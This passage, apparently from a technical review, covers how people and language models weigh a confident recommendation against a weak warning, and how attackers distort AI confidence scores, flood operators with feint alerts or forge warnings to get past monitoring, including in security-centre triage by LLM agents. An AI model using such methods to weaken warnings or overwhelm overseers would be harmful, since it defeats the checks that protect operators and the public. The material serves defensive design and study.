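Seeing the two assessments agree made people follow the combined advice more often, even when it was wrong, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. The agreement was weak evidence because all three assessments came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

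Participants were right to leave their decisions unchanged when they saw a conflict, because the advice in this experiment was equally reliable with and without one. Their mistake was to treat agreement as confirmation. The results therefore do not prove that people ignore useful warnings. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this design could not test whether people would have used the conflict if it had predicted errors. Participants also received no feedback that could teach them what a conflict meant, and the researchers did not record whether they looked at the separate assessments.

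Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people relied on an AI less when a second opinion disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. A weak warning could likewise lead an operator to distrust the AI making the recommendation in general, instead of checking the specific danger.

Overriding the AI was usually a mistake in the car experiment. Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. Always following the advice would have been more accurate than participants' final answers, which were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the display. Written explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points, but only because people followed the advice more often, as they caught no more of the AI's errors.

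According to Mishra and colleagues, a review of 106 experiments found that people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A person who decides between a primary and a secondary AI system can therefore reduce safety instead of improving it, unless they have evidence that the systems lack.

### From laboratory tasks to trained operators

Participants in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public, who lost a few points at most for a mistake. Trained operators can lose much more by missing a danger, which should make them less willing to ignore alarms. They also have procedures to follow. The American Airlines crew in Boston checked their aircraft before dismissing a warning, much as participants did when they could look at the data behind an alarm.

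Other differences probably make real operators respond less. In the chemical plant, responding meant clicking a button, and Manzey and colleagues think this may have exaggerated how readily people act on alarms. An operator who must halt an aircraft or a production line has more reason to hesitate. Danger was also far more common in the experiments than in most real operations. Even the group with the fewest true alarms saw one every few minutes, while a real operator may work for months without one.

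The experiments also gave people unusually good information. The students knew exactly what share of alarms were true, and their checks were always right. Operators usually have to guess that share from memory, and their checks can miss dangers. Manzey and colleagues say it is unknown how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people will use it instead of ignoring alarms.

The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to trained operators. Two findings seem more likely to apply, because they recur under different conditions. People adjust their responses to the share of warnings that are true, and they are more inclined to check a doubtful warning than to ignore it if they can check it and aren't overloaded. The results on conflicting AI advice are less certain because they come from a few studies in which participants weren't responsible for the outcome and judged income,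 reoffending, dating and car prices rather than immediate danger.

### Designing the display

The graded-warning experiments suggest that each level on a display should correspond to an action. The running example needs only three levels (proceed, check and stop). A weak warning against a confident recommendation belongs at the middle level, and its label should read "check" instead of "low confidence". Otherwise operators may treat it the way the students treated yellow alerts.

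A display can also show how similar conflicts turned out in the past. An operator learns much more from "Of 100 earlier cases like this, 3 were dangerous" than from two opposing recommendations. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people became better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw how uncertain the AI was or how likely it was to be right. Li and Steyvers's participants also made good use of an AI's confidence when it was informative and they received feedback. The figure must come from logged outcomes, because a conflict that does not predict errors gives people no reason to change their decision.

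The evidence for a warning should be on the same screen, so that an operator can check it without abandoning other work. For example, the display might open the relevant camera picture automatically. Designers may also need to delay routine tasks if the operator is busy, because the students went back to ignoring alarms when they had more to do, even though checking was no harder.

Showing operators that several systems agree can make wrong advice more persuasive, especially if the systems share data or a supplier. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. But operators would soon learn that the systems agree whenever no conflict is shown, and they might rely on that just as heavily. Nobody has yet tested whether this arrangement avoids the problem.

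Some decisions are better made before the warning appears. When no check is possible and more than half of the alarms are true, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response, since people respond to nearly all such alarms anyway. When most alarms are false but a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, they recommend requiring people to respond every time, as airlines do for collision-avoidance advisories. The equivalent in the running example would be to require a check of every weak warning and provide enough staff and time for it.

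## How language models respond to conflicting advice

The operator receiving the two signals may itself be a language model. For example, a software agent that plans a series of commands may have to decide what to do when a separate checker flags one of them. Experiments suggest that language models often misjudge how much weight to give such a warning.

### The two-turn experiment

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model's confidence moves when another model contradicts it. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a city, and calculated its confidence from recalibrated token probabilities. In a second turn, they told Gemma that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one. They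 had invented this adviser, which let them set its answer and accuracy. In a control condition, they withheld the adviser's answer. Gemma then gave a final answer.

The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer, replacing it with "xx" in half of the 36 conditions. Gemma's only record of that answer was the text in the prompt, so it could be hidden in a way that is impossible with human participants, who remember what they said. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each condition.

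The researchers compared Gemma with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. When an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, this observer multiplies the odds that the first answer is right by 30/70. The ratio of Gemma's change in confidence to the observer's is 1 when Gemma weights the advice correctly. The table shows the average ratios when the first answer was hidden.

| Model | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
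|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

All three models gave supporting advice almost the right weight but gave opposing advice far too much. When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0, corrected for the effect of seeing that answer.

The overreaction also appeared in the answers. An ideal observer switches answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence. When its first answer was hidden and the adviser was 60% accurate, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 92%. With a 70% accurate adviser, that threshold was 96%. Even with a 50% accurate adviser, no better than a coin toss, it was 77%.

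### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points on average, although this gave the model no new information. Opposing advice changed its answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own earlier choice a choice-supportive bias.

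Gemma did not simply copy its earlier answer. In a test that asked which of two numbers was even, researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8% of its own visible answers. Its bias toward keeping a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

A model can therefore give too much weight both to its own answer and to criticism, because the two errors push its confidence in opposite directions. Suppose a model is 80% confident that an action is safe, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time calls it dangerous. The model's confidence should fall by 17 points to 63%, so it should still proceed if wrongly proceeding and wrongly stopping are equally bad. If the fall is 2.58 times as large, confidence drops by 43 points to 37%, and the model stops.

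If the same model is shown its first answer, a ratio of 2.0 lowers its confidence by 34 points, but the visible answer adds back about 21. The model ends at about 67% and proceeds. This is close to the correct figure only because the two errors mostly cancel out. The calculation applies averages to a single case, and the size of the overreaction varied with the model's initial confidence.

The balance between the errors varies by model. When Gemma 3 27B could see its first answer, its final confidence after opposing advice was on average less than one point from the ideal. GPT-4o's was 25 points too low, and it changed its answer 83.8% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they note that deference alone would not explain why models weight supporting advice almost correctly.

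An agent that made a plan may stick to it too firmly when a checker objects. A separate model that weighs a primary model's recommendation against a secondary model's warning has no earlier answer of its own, so it may be more likely to overreact to the warning than to dismiss it. Hiding an agent's earlier recommendation from it would reduce its bias toward that recommendation, but that bias also limits overreaction to objections.

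Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found this bias in agents. It varied greatly with prompt wording and grew when agents perceived that they were in control. It may be weaker in larger models.

### Evidence from newer models

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on models released in 2026. Related studies of newer models differ on whether the main problem is overreacting to conflicting advice or sticking too firmly to an initial answer.

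Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how twelve models combine their own view of a problem with an answer from outside. On an arithmetic task, the nine models measured gave their initial log-odds a weight of 0.20 to 0.65, compared with 1 under Bayes' rule. They discounted their own view more when the outside answer came from a tool than when a user stated it, so they might give a checker's output more weight than the same message from a person.

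Discounting the initial view is especially harmful when danger is rare. After the primary's recommendation in the running example, the log-odds of danger are −5.78, mostly because of the low base rate. The warning should add 2.30, giving a 3.0% risk if errors are independent. A model that weighted the initial −5.78 by 0.65 but added the correct amount for the warning would put the risk at 19%, and one that weighted it by 0.20 would put the risk at 76%. Both figures are above the 14.5% threshold for stopping outright, so the model would stop when it should check. These calculations hypothetically extend results from arithmetic, where no answer was as improbable as a rare accident.

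Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did not find this discounting in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, which gave three small models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Between initial probabilities of 10% and 90%, a hint from a given source moved the log-odds by about the same amount on average, which means the models gave their initial view roughly full weight. The results may differ because these models reasoned at length before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of an answer directly.

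*DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it, and also found evidence that some models cling to it. In one type of problem, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly changed its answer from yes to no only 3.5% of the time, although this bias was much smaller in another type. Gemma 4 12B showed only a small bias. Several models correctly labelled the new information as weakening the conclusion but still answered yes in the same turn.

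Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between judging an answer and acting on it. When models had correctly rejected a proposed answer to a logic problem while checking it, they still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. An operator model may likewise identify a warning as false and still stop, or identify a danger and still proceed.

Larger models can come closer to Bayes' rule. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found a moderate correlation between large models' stated beliefs and those predicted by Bayes' rule. The tests included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the models still deviated systematically from the rule, even when prompted to follow it.

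### Confidence figures from other agents

Some systems pass numerical confidence from one agent to another. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, each agent's prompt lists its neighbours' yes-or-no positions and a probability for each. These numbers help only if they differ between right and wrong answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between models, found that agents' stated confidence before the debate averaged 99.45 out of 100 when they were right and 97.20 when they were wrong. An agent that received only these numbers could hardly tell which peers to believe.

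The same study shows that an agent that changes its answer after disagreement is not always responding to the other agents. It classified 1,923 cases as reconsideration and 960 as strict conformity, in which an agent stood by its answer when asked to reflect but then adopted a peer's. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when it could see neither its first answer nor the adviser's. To measure how much a warning influences a model, a designer therefore has to compare the model's decisions with and without the warning.

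A noncommittal message may lower a model's confidence more than a definite one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models' confidence fell about nine times as far when none of their peers committed to an answer as when six did. A vague low-confidence warning could have a similar effect, though the study looked at groups of peers rather than a single checker.

Asking the operator model how confident it is can also change its behaviour. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested models against persuasive messages and found that asking for a confidence score made them easier to sway in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The score may also be a poor guide, since Kumaran found that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

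### Telling the model how reliable the warning is

Stating a source's record should help a model weight its advice, and in the two-turn experiment higher stated accuracy did make models switch more often. But Guo and colleagues found that two newer, smaller models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, hardly used this information. Each question had four possible answers. Under Bayes' rule, if a source is right with probability *r* and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by:

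log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should therefore add 5.89 to this change, which multiplies the odds by about 360. It added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma, multiplying the odds by about 4.3 and 1.5. Hints from a source with 25% accuracy, which is no better than chance, still moved both models towards the suggested answer, as did hints from a source described as never right. Warnings not to trust a source weakened the effect of its hints but did not remove it.

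Both models moved away from an answer when told directly in the hint that it was wrong, but they did not treat a low accuracy figure as evidence against it. Stating the risk directly might therefore work better than describing the checker's record, although the experiment did not test this.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may cause the problem. They trained a small model on artificial questions with hints from an informative source and a worthless one, and rewarded it equally for following either. The model began to follow the worthless source too, though it still responded more to the informative one. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that this happened in Qwen or Gemma.

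These experiments gave accuracy as a single number, and whether it helps to state hit and false-alarm rates separately remains untested. The distinction matters when danger is rare. The secondary in the running example is right in 95.4% of cases, so a model that treated it like the adviser in the two-turn experiment would give a warning a likelihood ratio of 95.4/4.6, or about 21, instead of 10, and put the risk at 6.0% instead of 3.0%. When there was no warning, the model would make a larger mistake by dividing the odds of danger by 21, when they should fall by only about 38%.

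None of these studies tested models on operational tasks. The models answered quiz questions, solved puzzles or judged simulated trials. They never had to decide whether to halt a machine when danger was rare and an accident was 50 times as bad as a stop. The ratio of 2.58 is evidence that models can overreact to contradiction, but operators cannot use it as a correction factor for a model's decisions.

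### Leaving the calculation to a program

Designers can avoid many of these errors by having an ordinary program use the log of past outcomes to combine the signals, then apply the limits for proceeding, checking and stopping. In the running example, the program would always select a check when a warning followed a confident recommendation, regardless of how the secondary worded the warning.

*UMAS* (2026) similarly uses a formula for groups of language models. When an agent revises its answer after reading its peers' responses, the formula adjusts the agent's confidence according to how credible those peers are. There is also some evidence that statistical methods handle uncertainty better than language models do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied biochemical search problems and found that no arrangement of language models matched the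 best statistical model on average. This shortfall was not caused by the language models relying too heavily on prior knowledge.

The language model can still supply inputs that a simple program cannot obtain, such as what a written warning refers to or whether both systems relied on the same camera, but it should not invent the numbers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with language models, and the likelihood ratios calculated from their answers were infinite in 99.0% of cases for GPT-4o and 95.6% for Claude. One infinite ratio would override all the other evidence in the program, as the zero probabilities did in the example of the two doctors.

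Models' estimates of other systems' reliability can also be wrong. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), two models estimated the reliability of six advisers. Their estimates fell as misleading information became more common, but remained above the advisers' true accuracy when there was a lot of it. An underestimate can cause a model to disregard good evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which a reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate this reliability itself. If it gives no estimate, the game sets the reliability at 50% and the report has no effect, even though a report that is true 80% of the time can multiply the odds by up to 4.

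It is better for the model to choose a category and for the program to take the number from the log. If a model labels a warning "serious" in 60% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, the program should give that label a likelihood ratio of 6, even if the model reports 100% confidence. If the label depends on the same evidence as the warning, the program needs a single ratio for the label and the warning together.

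The program should also carry out the decision rather than just report the risk to the language model, which could misjudge that figure as it might have misjudged the original warning. The model may still detect something the log has never covered, so designers could let it request an extra check but not cancel a required one, since a needless check does far less harm than an accident.

Designers who do leave the weighing to a language model can test it on their own logged cases. They can ask the model for the probability of danger with and without the warning, then compare the change in log-odds with the correct value, which is 2.30 in the running example if errors are independent. Repeating the test with the model's earlier recommendation visible and then hidden would show whether seeing that recommendation makes the model respond less to the warning.

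## Attacks on warnings and on confidence reports

The hit rates and false-alarm rates in the running example describe cases that arise by chance, and they no longer hold once someone chooses the cases. If the two systems err independently, 18 of every 100 natural dangers get neither a warning from the secondary nor an objection from the primary. An attacker who works out what those 18 have in common can cause that kind of danger repeatedly, and the systems will then miss nearly all of the dangers.

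An attacker who can influence what the systems observe may want to lower the confidence of a true warning, so that it never reaches the operator or looks too weak to act on. The attacker may also want to raise the confidence of a wrong recommendation so that it goes ahead without a check, or to trigger so many false warnings that operators dismiss the true ones or stop working altogether.

The effect of distorted confidence depends on how a system handles uncertain cases. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) considers systems that send uncertain cases to a human. Making such a system less certain overloads the reviewers, and making it more certain lets bad cases skip review. By contrast, if a detector reports only dangers that score above a threshold, pushing a danger's score below that threshold means no one is warned.

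### Calibration attacks

Most research on deceiving AI systems concerns changes to an input that cause wrong answers. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) examines changes that distort a system's confidence but leave its answer the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not detect them.

They attacked two kinds of image classifier, using two collections of everyday images and one of German traffic signs. Each attack altered the images slightly, within a fixed limit. The table shows the results for one classifier on traffic signs, which classified 97.2% of the images correctly before and after every attack.

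| Aim of the attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.0% | 0.019 |
| Lower confidence | 59.1% | 0.396 |
| Raise confidence | 99.8% | 0.029 |
| Set confidence at random | 59.9% | 0.399 |
| Lower it for right answers, raise it for wrong ones | 59.7% | 0.419 |

Raising the classifier's confidence barely changed its calibration error because it was already confident and nearly always right. Calibration error is an average, which makes it a poor measure of the harm here, since the few wrong answers most need checking.

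Lowering confidence also took fewer queries to the classifier than raising it. For traffic signs the classifier had recognised with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 12 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 98 to raise it by ten. If danger detectors behave similarly, it would be easier to weaken a true warning than to strengthen a wrong recommendation.

Existing tools for spotting manipulated images often failed to detect attacks on confidence. On one dataset of everyday images, a detector separated ordinary attacks from untouched images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC fell to 0.71 for attacks that lowered confidence and to 0.52, close to chance (0.50), for attacks that raised it. It did much better against some of the attacks on traffic signs.

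A second model of a different design gives partial protection. Obadinma and colleagues built attacks against one classifier and used them on another. The second classifier's calibration error rose from 0.051 to between 0.104 and 0.196, depending on the method, whereas attacking the first classifier directly raised its error from 0.064 to 0.572. Even when the two classifiers' outputs were averaged, the attacks lowered average confidence from 92% to 71% or less.

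*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper's attack raised one classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any of its answers.

Both groups assumed an attacker who can alter a digital image directly, which is harder when the image comes from a camera on a moving car. Changing a language model's stated confidence may take much less skill. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence.

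### Defences against distorted confidence

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the attack that lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The table covers the same type of classifier as before.

| Defence | Calibration error, everyday images | Accuracy, everyday images | Calibration error, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 88.1% | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 88.0% | 0.396 |
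| Adversarial training | 0.431 | 79.0% | 0.160 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 0.225 | 88.0% | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 88.0% | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that adjusts all the scores with a single number, gave almost no protection because a correction fitted to normal inputs doesn't suit manipulated ones. The two most effective defences adjust the classifier's outputs after it produces them, but even these left errors several times as large as before the attack.

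Obadinma and colleagues designed compression scaling, which moves low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range. It assumes that an accurate classifier seldom deserves low confidence. This is awkward for an operator who uses low confidence as a reason to check, because the method would also raise scores that reflect genuine doubt.

Adversarial training teaches a model with manipulated examples. Ledda and colleagues argue that it protects against attacks in both directions, even though its usual purpose is to prevent wrong answers. For a choice between two classes, they derive what such a model reports when the true probability is *z* and the attack strength, or how far an attacker can shift the output, is *β*:

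reported probability = *z* − *β* × (2*z* − 1)

If the true probability is 90% and the attack strength is 0.1, the model reports 82%. Because its confidence starts lower, an attacker has to raise it further to reach near-certainty. Its answer is also hard to change, which makes it hard to push the model to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. However, the model is underconfident when nobody is attacking.

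In tests, adversarial training has given only partial protection. In Obadinma and colleagues' tests, it reduced the calibration error but lowered accuracy on everyday images by nine percentage points. In Emde and colleagues' ImageNet test, a model trained this way had a calibration error of 9.0% before any attack, more than twice that of the ordinary model. An attack that made the trained model less confident raised its error to 13.5%.

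### What certified bounds guarantee

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. Emde and colleagues therefore calculate the worst calibration that any attack of limited size could cause. They start with a classifier that is guaranteed to give the same answer, and to keep its confidence between a lower and an upper limit, as long as the change to the input stays within that size. One way to get these guarantees is to add random noise to many copies of the input and combine the predictions.

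The Brier score is worst when an attacker pushes the confidence in every right answer down to its lower limit and the confidence in every wrong answer up to its upper limit. Suppose a classifier gives ten answers at 90% confidence and nine are right, which gives a Brier score of 0.090. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 70% and 97%, they can raise the score to at most 0.175.

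The expected calibration error is harder to bound, because changing a score can also move it into a different group. Emde and colleagues use an optimisation program to search for the most harmful arrangement. The result is approximate, so it is weaker than the exact bound on the Brier score.

Neither figure covers changes above the chosen size, such as a blocked sensor or a staged scene. Both are also averages, so calibration may be much worse in the rare cases where a weak warning contradicts a confident recommendation. An answer can also be wrong even if it is guaranteed not to change.

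For a single decision, the limits on confidence may be more useful than the average. Suppose a detector reports only scores of 0.30 or more, and a case scores 0.28 with an upper limit of 0.40. A small manipulation could have lowered the score enough to keep the warning from the operator, so a cautious designer might have such cases checked automatically.

### Informational denial of service

Attackers can also exhaust the person who reads the confidence scores, without changing the scores themselves. Huang and Zhu call this informational denial of service in *RADAMS* (2021). The attacker launches many feints, which do little damage but trigger alerts, and hides real attacks among them. In their example, repeated failed logins to a database keep the operators of a nuclear plant busy while the attacker slowly changes the reactor's temperature.

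Their model treats feints and real attacks as a random sequence in which the type and target of each attack depend on the one before. The operator sees only a category label for each alert, such as its source or how critical it is, and has to inspect it to learn whether it comes from a feint. How well the inspection goes depends on the operator's expertise, efficiency and stress. The model includes the Yerkes-Dodson law, the psychological finding that performance improves with pressure up to a point and then declines. It also includes the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already put in.

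The proposed defence makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that the operator can finish inspecting the others. A learning program chooses these categories based on the results of earlier inspections. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%. Because the operators were also simulated, the result shows that managing attention can help under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't measure how much it would help real staff. The defence also gives attackers a reason to find out which categories it makes less noticeable.

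### Alert triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Its analysts begin with triage, deciding whether to close each alert or pass it on for investigation. Large centres often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025).

Estimates of how many alerts are false differ widely. Wei and colleagues cite a share near 99% from a study of analysts' views by AlAhmadi and colleagues, and 40–45% from industry reports by Orca Security and Enterprise Strategy Group. Part of the gap may come from how "false" is defined, since many alerts correctly identify a suspicious pattern that has an innocent explanation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements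 by Yang and colleagues at one large centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

Many centres use AI to filter or rank these alerts. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of such systems and found few reports of production systems using common protections against deliberate deception. They also warn that feeding analysts' decisions back into the filters could create blind spots that an attacker controls. For example, an attacker might keep triggering a harmless version of an alert until the system learns to suppress it.

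CORTEX, the system that Wei and colleagues built, divides triage among several language-model agents that gather evidence and compare findings. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. CORTEX escalates an alert if any of its specialised checks flags it. This rule is cautious, but it lets anyone who can trigger one of those checks create work for analysts at will.

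*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compares five common ways of organising a language model's reasoning on the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a recorded attack. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and could search the surrounding activity logs. The main concern was missed attacks. The best approach missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%, and there were 26 attack alerts that all five missed.

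The models often treated a failure to find evidence as a sign of safety. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Two approaches asked the model to review its own decisions, and the reviews corrected 41 decisions but made 211 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges. AIDA missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

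The independent challenge does not seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. The judge reduced false alarms, since all 31 times it overruled the first agent, that agent had wanted to escalate a harmless alert. In a smaller test, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of attack alerts, the same share as the full system. The improvement more likely comes from how the first agent investigates, since it records an empty search as a gap in the evidence instead of a reason to close the alert.

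The alerts may also have been unusually easy to sort. Two types of web-server error accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a fixed rule that escalated both types would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Attack alerts were also far more common than in the centre that Yang and colleagues measured. If 0.01% of alerts were real and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day would receive about one real alert a day and escalate 117 harmless ones. The recorded attacker was not trying to deceive an AI triage system.

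### A warning that an attacker can trigger

Suppose an attacker in the running example can make the secondary warn at will, and the operator cannot tell these forged warnings from genuine ones. The attacker forges warnings at random in some of the cases where the secondary would otherwise not warn. The next table covers the 9,732 cases in which the primary recommends proceeding, assuming the two systems err independently. Ignoring every warning would lose 1,500 units.

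| Silent cases given a forged warning | Warnings | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Loss if every warning stops work | Loss if every warning leads to a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 | 3.0% | 1,300 | 1,030 |
| 10% | 1,333 | 3.4 | 1.0% | 2,143 | 1,091 |
| 50% | 5,066 | 1.3 | 0.4% | 5,516 | 1,333 |
| All | 9,732 | 1 | 0.3% | 9,732 | 1,635 |

As the attacker forges more warnings, the likelihood ratio of a warning falls towards 1, because forged warnings are equally common in dangerous and safe cases. Stopping at every warning soon becomes worse than ignoring them all, but checking them remains worthwhile until the attacker forges warnings in about 78% of the cases that would otherwise have none.

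This assumes that the operator can check everything. If the operator has time to check only 400 warnings, chosen at random, they find about 11 dangers when nobody is forging warnings, 4 when the attacker forges them in 10% of the cases that would otherwise have no warning, and 1 or 2 when the attacker forges them in 50%. Most of the dangers then go unchecked, even though the attacker has hidden nothing.

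An attacker who is also causing the danger knows which cases are safe and can forge warnings only in those. If the attacker forges warnings in 37.5% of the safe cases that would otherwise have none, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Above that percentage, a warning is evidence of safety, and an operator who still relied on the old ratio of 10 would check the wrong cases.

An operator can detect a flood of forged warnings by tracking the warning rate. Warnings normally accompany about 4% of the primary's recommendations to proceed. If an attacker forges them in a tenth of the cases that would otherwise have no warning, the rate rises to almost 14%. The operator can then stop using the old likelihood ratio before the log contains enough outcomes to estimate a new one.

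### Checks through a separate channel

No fixed response to forgeable warnings is safe against every attacker. If operators start ignoring warnings after repeated false alarms, an intruder can trigger false alarms for a few days and then attack. If operators stop work at each warning, a saboteur who only wants to halt the operation can do so by triggering warnings. An attacker who learns which rule the operators follow can choose the strategy that exploits it.

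Making warnings harder to forge helps against both. A digital signature can prove that a message came from the secondary system. This stops an attacker who sends fake messages, but not one who shows the sensor a fake danger. Making attacks require more resources can also limit the damage. Huang and Zhu describe an "attacker's dilemma" in which the most destructive floods of feints require more resources than the attacker can sustain.

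With a check through a separate channel, the operator doesn't have to decide how far to trust the warning. In the running example, the check flags 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones. Even if forged warnings have made the secondary worthless, leaving a 0.3% risk, a flag from the check raises the risk to 5.3%, above the 2% threshold for stopping. A clear result lowers it to 0.03%. The saboteur then causes a short check instead of a stop, and the intruder still has to get past the check.

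These figures hold only if the attacker cannot influence the check as well. Another model that examines the same manipulated image is not an independent check, as the attacks that carried over between classifiers show. Another agent that reads the same search results is not independent either. When Tsegai and colleagues tried AIDA on a second recorded attack, it missed one of 20 attack alerts because the first agent's search had found too little and the other two agents relied on the same incomplete record. A different sensor or a call to someone on site who can look would be more independent.

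An attacker can also flood a separate channel if every warning triggers a check. When there are too many warnings to check, operators can choose which ones to check at random, so the attacker can't predict which will go unchecked. Operators should also check a few cases without warnings, because an attacker can suppress warnings by lowering the detector's scores.

If no separate check is possible, the choice depends on how much harm stopping would do. Pausing a program that deletes old files is nearly harmless, so an operator can heed even warnings that may be forged. But if a car brakes hard on a motorway at every warning, an attacker could cause accidents by forging warnings.
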